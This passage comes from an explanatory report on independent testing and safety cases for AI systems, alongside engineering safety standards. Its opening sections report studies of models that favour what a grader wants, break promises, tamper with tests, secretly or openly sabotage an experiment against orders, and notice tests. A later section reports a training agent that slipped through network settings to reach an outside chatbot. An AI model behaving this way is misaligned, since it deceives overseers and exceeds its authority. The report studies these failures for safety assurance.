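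Højmark and colleagues then examined four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly preferred the grader as training went on, whether the competing party was the leadership, users or European law. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

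The researchers also tried a choice that matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
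|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

After training, broken promises fell from 24 to 9 per cent in the right-hand column but more than doubled in the left-hand column. A developer who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The later model had become more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted, which would look like an improvement on any test whose grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

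Højmark and colleagues argue that this tendency could weaken alignment training as well as alignment tests. Developers usually try to correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by training it on more varied cases. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score well on all of them, so training does not push it to change. The tendency seems to be stronger in models that have learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that tampered with the tests of its own code. On short programming tasks, this version's preference for the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

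The o3 result comes from versions of the model from one training run, without the safety training a released model receives. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers had to refine their documents extensively before the method gave reliable results. If the method finds no preference for the grader in a future model, that could mean the model is sound or that the documents did not work. The evidence shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model with this preference, but not how common the preference is in released models.

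### New scenarios for models that had passed

Another way to check a repair is to look for different failures in the repaired models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, using new fictional scenarios in which recent models worked as agents with wide access to a company's files and messages. In one, the agent is helping an AI laboratory with an experiment after the project leader overruled the agent's objection to it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

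Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The five Claude models in the comparison, which all came after Anthropic's work on blackmail, never interfered secretly. But in 39 of their 100 runs, they blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team that they had. The rate ranged from 2 runs in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the team is much better than sabotage because people can then put things right, but the models still exceeded their authority, and a perfect score on the blackmail test did not predict this.

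Evaluation awareness also complicates these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. This gives no sign that suspecting a test made it behave better, but there are too few runs to settle the question. The Claude models rarely or never mentioned such a suspicion, which is only weak evidence that they had none. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned one.

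Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and refined this one mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates they report are therefore not a ranking of the models or an estimate of how often any of them would interfere in real work.

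## What independent evidence do safety standards ask for?

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical devices have long needed evidence from outside the development process, and their safety standards describe what that evidence should be. Some of these standards are voluntary, but regulators accept compliance with many of them as grounds for approving a product. The older standards were written for software that people code from detailed requirements, and standards bodies are still adapting them to models that learn from data.

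EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes the main guidance on learned systems in aviation. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft industry standard on the same subject. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case of a learned component.

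| Document | Where it applies | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (1998) | Electronic safety systems in general | Dangerous failures are rarer than a limit that depends on the hazard |
| ISO 26262 (2011) | Electronics in road vehicles | Faults do not create an unreasonable risk |
| DO-178C (2011) | Aircraft software | The software meets its requirements and does nothing unintended |
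| UL 4600 (2020) | Driverless cars and other autonomous products | A safety case covers the whole product throughout its life |
| AMLAS (2021) | Learned components in any industry | The component meets requirements that follow from the hazards of the whole system |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Driver assistance and automated driving | The vehicle is acceptably safe even when nothing is broken |
| EASA's guidance (2024) | Machine learning in aviation | The model performs as required throughout its operating conditions |
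| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | A safety argument written for the project supports the AI parts |
| FDA change plans (2024) | AI in American medical devices | Each planned update passes a test fixed in advance |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk AI in the European Union | Accuracy and robustness suit the intended purpose |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Machine learning in aviation | The learned part meets requirements set for the whole system |

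### From a hazard to a pass mark

Under IEC 61508, engineers start with a hazard and work out how far a safety function has to reduce the risk. They then give the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, level 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 means fewer than one in 100 million. These limits are absolute. Since no practical test can confirm the lowest rates, the standard also prescribes how to design and check the software, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

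*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes DO-178C as the main document that European, American and Canadian authorities use for aircraft software. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, they have to find out whether a test or requirement is missing, or whether the code does something nobody asked for. This check reveals very little about a neural network, because processing a single image runs almost every line of its code, whatever the network has learned. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortcomings of the older aviation standards to the shift from requirements to data.

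ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a driverless car can hit someone while every part works as designed, for example because its network never learned to recognise a person lying in the road. ISO 21448 covers these cases. It classifies driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer runs targeted tests and shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also show that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough, for instance by driving long distances on ordinary roads.

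The developer has to decide beforehand what "rare enough" means. If it accepts one harmful event in ten million kilometres, then by the rule of three it needs 30 million kilometres without any such event.

AMLAS derives a pass mark for a single learned component. In Paterson and colleagues' main example, the hazard is a car that fails to stop at a stop sign. Engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many camera frames will show each sign and how much room the car needs to brake. In the example, they conclude that the network must

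- detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres,
- report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Machine-learning engineers usually measure such a network by its mean average precision, a single score that combines missed objects, false alarms and errors of position. Paterson and colleagues set a minimum of 0.90. A network might reach that score, and so pass verification, with few false alarms but too many missed signs. The developer therefore also has to show that any network reaching the score meets all three requirements. In AMLAS this is a separate step, in which experts review the new requirement or engineers simulate a car that meets it and observe what happens.

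Other standards leave the pass mark to the developer. UL 4600, of which Koopman was the principal author, lists many topics that a safety case has to address, but sets no limit on crashes and no minimum number of test miles. ISO publishes only the introduction and table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 for free. In that introduction, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) explains that uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The standard instead offers principles for an argument that each project has to make for itself. This is a reasonable response to a new technology, but it allows two carmakers to comply while accepting very different risks, so a buyer can't tell from compliance alone what limit a carmaker chose.

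### Data that the developers have not used

AMLAS divides data into three parts. Developers use the development data to train models and compare versions, and the internal test data to choose among candidates for release. They test a model on the verification data only once they consider it fit for release, and this data must be collected and managed independently of development. Most of the repeated testing is therefore done on the internal test data instead of the verification data, where it would make the final test unreliable.

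For safety-related systems, EASA requires a test set that has no data point in common with the training and validation sets. A developer could meet this condition and still train on one frame of video and test on another taken a tenth of a second later, because the two frames are different data points. EASA adds that more critical applications should have stricter requirements for independence, and leaves the applicant to define them.

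EASA warns that if a model fails the final test, another round of development may invalidate the test set, in which case the developers need a new one. Paterson and colleagues recommend studying the conditions in which the model failed and collecting more data about them. Studying the failures is good engineering, but it makes the old verification data part of development, so a second attempt needs fresh data under AMLAS too.

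EASA wants the final data to be complete and representative of the conditions in which the model will work. Under AMLAS, the data need not be complete or balanced, but should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. A safety claim needs both kinds of evidence, because a score on difficult cases does not estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use, and a score on representative cases can miss a rare hazard. EASA comes closer to asking for both, since it also wants tests on edge cases, on inputs from outside the intended conditions and on inputs designed to make the model fail.

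No test set can include everything. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. EASA suggests covering every pair of operating conditions. If that means every pair of levels, such as thick fog with a dark scene, there are only 183 pairs here. Each image covers 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could include them all. But Paterson and colleagues consider a partly hidden sign in fog and low light especially hard, and a test that covers every pair might not include that combination of three conditions. EASA accepts that nobody can settle such questions by formula and, drawing on a research project it supported, concludes that judging whether a data set is complete usually takes extensive expert work.

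EASA also wants a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model could do on new data than on its training data. Statistical theory offers this one, in the form EASA gives:

gap < √((*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of examples that models of this type could fit however they were labelled. With a *d* of one million, ten million training examples and a δ of 5 per cent, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless. Reducing that limit to 1.4 points, the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 10,000 fresh test items, would take roughly 60 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead, so even its most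 theoretical requirement depends in practice on a held-out test.

The documents also use different names for that test. EASA and AMLAS call it verification. EASA uses "validation" both for comparing versions of a model during training, as machine-learning developers do, and for checking that requirements are right, as engineers do. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model had passed "learning process validation" under EASA's guidance before it was tested on any held-out data. The table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 lists "safety validation" of the AI system as a late stage of testing. The EU AI Act follows machine-learning usage in defining validation data and testing data separately.

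### Who has to do the checking

DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software and requires independence for 30 of them. At level C, two levels down, it requires independence for 5 of 62. Independence here means that someone other than the author of an item, or a suitable tool, checks it, so a colleague of the author can qualify.

IEC 61508 requires more independence as the risk rises. An independent person may carry out the safety assessment at level 1, but an independent organisation must do it at level 4. At the levels in between, the choice depends partly on how novel the design is and how much experience the developer has with similar ones. Most learned systems would count as novel, which favours the stricter choice. At ISO 26262's most demanding level, the assessor must come from another department or company and be independent of the project in management, resources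 and authority to release the product. This resembles the managerial and financial independence the Shuttle committee wanted. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case.

In aviation, the authority that approves the product is an outside checker. In a paper for a conference of regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that each authority ask what it can review directly and "what may need independent assessment". EASA gives no general answer, but says the effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the system.

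In the AI Act's definition of testing data, an "independent evaluation" is one that uses data kept separate from training, and the developer may carry it out. Developers also assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as sorting job applications. A stricter procedure, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex 7*, applies to some biometric systems. An outside organisation called a notified body assesses the developer's quality management system and technical documentation. Many medical devices already need a notified body under the EU's device rules, and guidance from the MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, explains that those rules and the AI Act apply together. An amendment in 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so nobody yet knows how well self-assessment will work.

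### When a clean record counts as proof

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 let developers reuse a part on the strength of its record, under the heading "proven in use". Safety engineers accept such an argument only under strict conditions. IEC 61508 requires the part to have a clearly restricted function, and evidence about the specific configuration that the developer wants to reuse. ISO 26262 gives figures for how long the record has to be. For its most demanding level, the rate of incidents that could endanger someone has to be below one in a billion hours, with 70 per cent confidence. If *t* is the number of hours without an incident, then

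e^(−*t* ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.3

so *t* is about 1.2 billion hours. This is the rule of three with a lower standard of confidence, which replaces the 3 with 1.2.

A conventional part can reach this figure. If a million cars use the same brake controller and each car runs 400 hours a year, the controller accumulates 1.2 billion hours in three years. Waymo's 271 million miles, at 25 miles per hour, come to about 11 million hours, less than a hundredth of the requirement. The total for any single release is smaller. If a company replaces the software every month in a fleet of 3,000 cars, and each car drives 12 hours a day, one release accumulates about 1.1 million hours before the next arrives.

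The comparison is harsh because ISO 26262 sets this target for faults in electronic components, not driving mistakes. But it explains why safety engineers are reluctant to call a frequently updated system proven in use, even when its record is good. DO-178C likewise accepts a product's service history as evidence if the applicant can show that the product was stable, that it was used in similar conditions and that its problems were reliably recorded.

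### What happens after an update

Engineers cannot easily trace what retraining has changed, so standards for learned systems need their own rules for updates. Bello and colleagues describe the strictest rule, under which developers freeze the network before qualification and must restart the whole process after any later change. EASA's 2024 guidance rules out systems that continue to learn while in use.

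Even a change that involves no new training needs checking. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a network that developers have to compress to fit a car's computer. Compression makes the network's parameters less precise and may reduce its performance, so engineers rerun the verification on the car's own hardware. Using a product can also reveal that the requirements were incomplete. When developers applied AMLAS to a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they found in use that it could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Their original analysis had missed this hazard, so they had to reconsider the analysis as well as the model. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, which treats an updated model as one that needs approval again.

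The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers medical device makers a more flexible arrangement. A law passed in 2022 allows it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. Suppose a company sells a tool that predicts sepsis and expects to retrain it every year. Its plan has three parts:

1. The company describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on recent patients.
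2. It sets out how it will collect data, keep test data apart from training data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. It also states the results that the update has to achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they could affect one another.

If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application. An update that misses its targets stays off the market, and a change outside the plan goes through the normal process. The main advantage is that the company commits to a test before it knows the result, so it can't choose one that happens to favour the new version.

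A plan can still be weak if it compares each version only with the last. If it allows sensitivity to fall by up to one percentage point per update, ten updates could reduce it from 90 to 80 per cent even though each one passed. Setting an absolute minimum for sensitivity would prevent this. The company should also collect new test data for successive updates. The FDA's advance approval makes the test method more independent, but the company still carries out the tests itself.

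Under the AI Act, a developer normally has to repeat its assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after sale, however, changes that the developer specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial. American medical regulators and European legislators are therefore both willing to approve some changes in advance, whereas EASA's 2024 guidance does not accept any model that changes itself in service. One reason for the difference is that a doctor can often overrule a diagnostic tool if an update goes wrong, while a pilot may have only seconds to notice a mistake.

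### Aviation's unfinished standard

The SAE and EUROCAE standard would give aircraft makers an agreed way to gain approval for learned systems. Its first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before deployment. It also covers systems only up to level C, where a failure could burden the crew or injure someone but would not be expected to kill anyone.

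SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, so improving on the previous version does not by itself qualify a model. But they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds, so a qualified model will still make some mistakes. Whether the standard protects passengers will depend on how well engineers derive those thresholds from the hazards, as in the stop-sign example.

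In August 2025, the two bodies were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but they missed that date. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group's next meeting is scheduled for 7 December. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

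EASA's binding rules are also incomplete. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025 as part of its response to the AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March, EASA had not responded to them as of September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. The US Federal Aviation Administration is instead learning from individual applications before setting broader standards. This lets it respond to real products sooner, but developers have less idea in advance of what evidence will be enough.

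### Why general-purpose models fit badly

Most of these documents assume a product with a defined job. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for conventional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. According to mefby's essay *EASA AI concept paper*, EASA limits its guidance to systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. A chatbot's operating conditions include anything that anyone might type, whereas a stop-sign detector has a list of weather conditions to test.

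EASA's rules for ready-made models are hard to apply to language models. A company that builds a ready-made model into an aircraft system has to identify the functions it does not need and prepare to deactivate them. If the company wanted a language model only to summarise maintenance reports, it would have to switch off abilities such as writing poems and giving medical advice. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, because the same parameters contribute to all these tasks.

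The company would also struggle to show that its test data was independent. It can avoid testing on its own training data, but the supplier may have trained the model on much of the public internet without publishing a list of what it used. EASA lets the company rely on the supplier's documentation for several requirements about how the model learned. If the documentation is inadequate, the company has to meet those requirements itself, which is hard without access to the training data.

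The best reply is that only the product needs approval, not the general-purpose model inside it. EASA's conference paper states that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer who compares every summary with the original report provides that check, so the language model itself needs much less evidence. This works where checking takes little effort and the engineer keeps doing it carefully. EASA also warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The Waymo assistant, for example, was a human in the loop and still wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals.

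The reply also does not help with a chatbot that the public can use for any purpose, because the product is then as general as the model. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for risks to society at large. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice as one way to comply. It asks these developers to have independent outsiders evaluate each model, unless they can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed. A comparison with an older model can then replace new outside tests, so the evidence is only as good as the older model's assessment and the grounds for applying it to the new model.

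## How would a safety claim for a learned system be supported?

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots in a small town. A loaded robot weighs 80 kilograms, drives in the cycle lane at up to 15 kilometres per hour and sees with a neural network trained on camera images. It has to stop at a pedestrian crossing if anyone is there. Six months of training have cut missed stops from one in 50 to one in 2,000 on the company's own scenarios. The council wants to know whether the robots are safe at crossings. The company can't answer with the one-in-2,000 figure because it used those scenarios to choose between versions.

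### Writing down the claim

The company starts with a claim that evidence could contradict:

*Version 4.2 of the robot, working with its remote operators, fails to stop at fewer than one in 1,000 occupied crossings in this town, by day or under street lighting, in any weather except snow and ice.*

A crossing is occupied if someone is on it or stepping onto it. The robot fails if any part of it enters an occupied crossing. The operational domain consists of the place, lighting and weather.

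The limit has to come from the harm. Say that pedestrians usually see the robot and step back, so that one failure in 200 ends in a collision, and that one collision in 50 causes a serious injury. Then

serious injuries per encounter = 1/1,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 1 in 10 million

Twenty robots that each meet 50 occupied crossings a day have 1,000 encounters a day. At the limit, they would fail once a day, hit someone about every 200 days and seriously injure someone about every 27 years. The council might accept that but not 1,000 robots, which would seriously injure someone about every 200 days at the same failure rate. Its approval should therefore also state the size of the fleet.

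Meeting the limit may not be enough. Under British safety regulation, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends to AI developers. If slowing to walking pace before every crossing would add a few seconds to each delivery, the company should make the robots do it, whatever the test result. A named person, whom safety engineers call the risk owner, then accepts the remaining risk.

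### Freezing the version and fixing the pass rule

Before the test, the company records a digital fingerprint of the network's parameters and all the other software, and lists the cameras, brakes and operators' screens. If it changes any of them later, it has to make a new argument that the test result still applies.

The company and the council also agree how many encounters the test needs. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 independent encounters if the robot may not fail at all. A rule that tolerates one failure needs more. The number, *n*, is the one at which a robot that fails once in 1,000 encounters has only a 5 per cent chance of failing at most once:

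0.999ⁿ + *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4,740. Under either rule, a robot at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the longer test is fairer to a good robot:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 3,000 | Chance of at most one failure in 4,740 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 94% | 99.6% |

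A robot that fails once in 2,000 encounters meets the limit but will probably fail either test. So before the company pays for a test, it needs a robot that fails about a tenth as often as the limit allows.

The company also has to choose one rule in advance. Planning for 3,000 encounters and then extending the test to 4,740 after one failure gives a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent. To keep the option of extending and hold that chance at 5 per cent, the company needs longer tests. It could agree beforehand to pass the robot with no failures in 3,400 encounters or one in 5,320. Here it chooses 4,740 encounters and at most one failure.

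### Who holds the scenarios

An outside test house surveys the town's crossings to find out when people use them. It then draws a random list of crossings and times, weighted by how often each is occupied, and sends robots there with an attendant who can stop them. The testers count a failure whenever the attendant has to stop a robot from entering an occupied crossing. The developers don't see the list or the footage until the testers have given their verdict.

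Twenty robots could finish the encounters in five days, but five days in June would not include wet leaves or a rush hour after dark. The testers therefore either spread the encounters over a year or limit the claim to summer.

The crossings matter in the same way. If failures depend mostly on features of the crossing, such as a bend or an overgrown hedge, then 4,740 encounters at 30 crossings are closer to 30 observations than to 4,740. This doesn't matter if the town has only those 30 crossings, but it does if the company wants to expand. Even if the 30 were typical of crossings elsewhere, up to one in ten of the others could have a feature that makes the robot fail.

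### Hazards that the random test can miss

A robot whose network never recognises wheelchair users could still meet the limit if only one encounter in 5,000 involves a wheelchair user on the crossing. The test has a 39 per cent chance of including no wheelchair users, and the pass rule allows one failure, so a robot with this fault and no other would pass about three times in four.

The company therefore needs a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the robot could hurt someone and sets a limit for each. The list draws on accident reports, disability groups and the robot's past failures. The testers then stage the listed hazards on a closed course. If the robot completes 300 varied runs with dummies in wheelchairs without a failure, the testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100 such cases.

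The remote operators need to be tested too. Suppose the robot asks for help in one encounter out of 50, and the operator wrongly tells it to go in one reply out of 100. Those errors alone cause a failure in one encounter out of 5,000, which is a fifth of the limit. If operators on a busy night shift are wrong in one reply out of 20, their errors alone reach the limit, however good the network is. The testers can measure this by mixing prepared requests into ordinary shifts, so that operators don't know which replies are being tested.

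Simulation lets the company try millions of combinations of weather, speed and pedestrian, and choose the worst ones to test with real robots. To find out how far to trust the simulator, engineers recreate several hundred real approaches in it and compare the stopping distances. If simulated robots stop 1.2 metres short of the crossing on a wet road and real ones stop 0.6 metres short, the simulator makes the robot look safer than it is. Simulated runs don't count towards the 4,740 even when the match is close, because they all share whatever errors the simulator has.

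### Monitoring that could prove the claim wrong

Once the robots are in service, the company can't rely on their logs to find failures, because a network that misses a pedestrian will record an empty crossing. People therefore have to watch video from a random sample of approaches, say one in ten.

If the robot's failure rate were exactly at the limit, 10,000 reviewed encounters would contain about ten failures. Four or fewer would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, and 16 or more would refute it with the same confidence. A count from five to 15 would do neither, but a company with robots already on the street will be tempted to read it as good news. The company should therefore commit beforehand to suspending the service at the fifth failure. A robot ten times better than the limit would reach five failures less than once in 200 such periods.

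Reviewing 10,000 encounters at this pace takes 100 days, during which a robot whose failure rate is at the limit would fail about 100 times. The company therefore needs a rule for responding faster to the worst events, such as halting the fleet after any collision with a pedestrian until someone has investigated it.

### After a failed test

Suppose version 4.2 fails three times in the 4,740 encounters. The testers give the team the footage, which shows that two of the three pedestrians stepped out from behind a parked van. The team adds all the test recordings to the training data, collects more scenes with vans, and trains version 4.3. In simulated replays, the new version stops at every crossing where version 4.2 failed.

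The replays are a useful check that the old faults have gone, but version 4.3 was trained on those encounters, so the test house has to draw new ones for the second test.

A pass is also weaker evidence when the company can make repeated attempts. If it keeps submitting versions that are no better than the limit, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five passes is 23 per cent. A council that expects several attempts can divide the 5 per cent between them, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. With one failure allowed, the first attempt then needs about 5,570 encounters and the second about 6,380. Because each retry requires a longer test, the company has some reason to submit a robot only when it is ready.

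The company's development records still have uses:

| Record | What it helps with |
|---|---|
| Scores on the company's own scenarios | Deciding whether a version is worth an outside test |
| Footage of past failures | Listing hazards, and checking that old faults have not returned |
| An inventory of the training data | Finding conditions the network has rarely seen, so that testers can stage them |
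| Design decisions and the reasons for them | Explaining why dangerous faults should be rare |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the last kind of record much more weight than most machine-learning developers do. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". How far this applies to the robot depends on the claim. The company can directly test a limit of one failure in 1,000 with a few thousand encounters, but no affordable test can confirm a limit of one serious injury in 10 million. For that claim, it relies on design choices such as low weight, soft bumpers and brakes that engage if a camera fails.

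### Safety cases for frontier models

In 2024, researchers began to adapt this kind of argument to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four arguments that a developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try and, for more advanced models, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research agenda the same year. Its researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks the skills for dangerous cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

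*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises this work from the point of view of older industries. Most of the work starts when a finished model is ready for release, so it leaves out the decisions that shaped the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) likewise urges developers to do their risk work before the final training run, partly because the work is less of a burden then. Some of the templates also have gaps in their logic. In the cyberattack template, test results sit directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, with no argument connecting them. The robot company would make the same mistake if it reported 4,740 encounters without explaining why they resembled the town's crossings.

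The same critique is less convincing when it treats OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training as an example of risk reduction. The paper suggests that the developer may accept any scheming that remains after training as residual risk. But a risk owner needs to know how large that risk is. Because the models had become better at recognising tests, nobody knows how often they scheme in real use, and nobody had said what rate would be acceptable.

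### What OpenAI has committed itself to

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

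OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and describes the company's current practice. A model is first used in research, without internet access, then by staff for everyday work, and finally by the public. Before each move, the company reviews both the model and its safeguards. It may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Outsiders also test the most capable models before release.

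The measures for the research stage come closest to the robot example. OpenAI states that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it makes claims about containment rather than about the model. One claim is that a central system stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outsider with access could test that limit, and a single stop that took longer would contradict the claim.

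However, the 35 seconds cover only the last step. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If people spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference. The safety claim should limit the total time from the first forbidden message to the halt, including the time people take to respond, just as the robot's failure rate includes its operators.

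OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the company from deploying a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but sets no numerical threshold. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. A test result therefore can't show that the rule has been broken until those leaders decide how much is sufficient.

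### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that the risk of certain catastrophes from its models is low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its reviews are the nearest thing frontier AI has to an independent assessment of a safety case.

A review can find the evidence for a safety claim inadequate even when the reviewer agrees with the claim. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative. Even if 16 people chosen at random all gave the same answer, up to 17 per cent of their colleagues could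 disagree. METR (2026) also found that a missing answer had been counted as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

Anthropic's August report assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The company's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. The public version of the report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, with a central figure just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

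In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it said that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

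An estimate of 1.97 does not show that the true figure is below two. A robot that failed 97 times in 100,000 encounters would have a measured failure rate just under one in 1,000, but its true rate could be as high as 1.15 in 1,000. It would therefore fail a test that required 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000. A threshold meant as an early warning calls for at least as much caution, so it should be treated as crossed until the evidence clearly shows otherwise.

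The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also rewrote two of its thresholds. One used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" someone make novel weapons, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help people trying to make such weapons but do not meet the new threshold, so the change affected the result. A company should change a threshold it finds is in the wrong place, but Anthropic could avoid suspicion by judging each model under the threshold in force when testing began and applying the new one from the next model on.

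The missing filters reported in The Next Web's headline are a failure of monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, notes that the gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for revealing much that it could have kept private. Still, any earlier argument that relied on those filters was wrong for those contractors' chats, and the company's monitoring had not revealed the error.

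### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Critics of these reviews object that the developer controls the evidence. For its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR had almost three months of access to internal measurements and staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Readers can't check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

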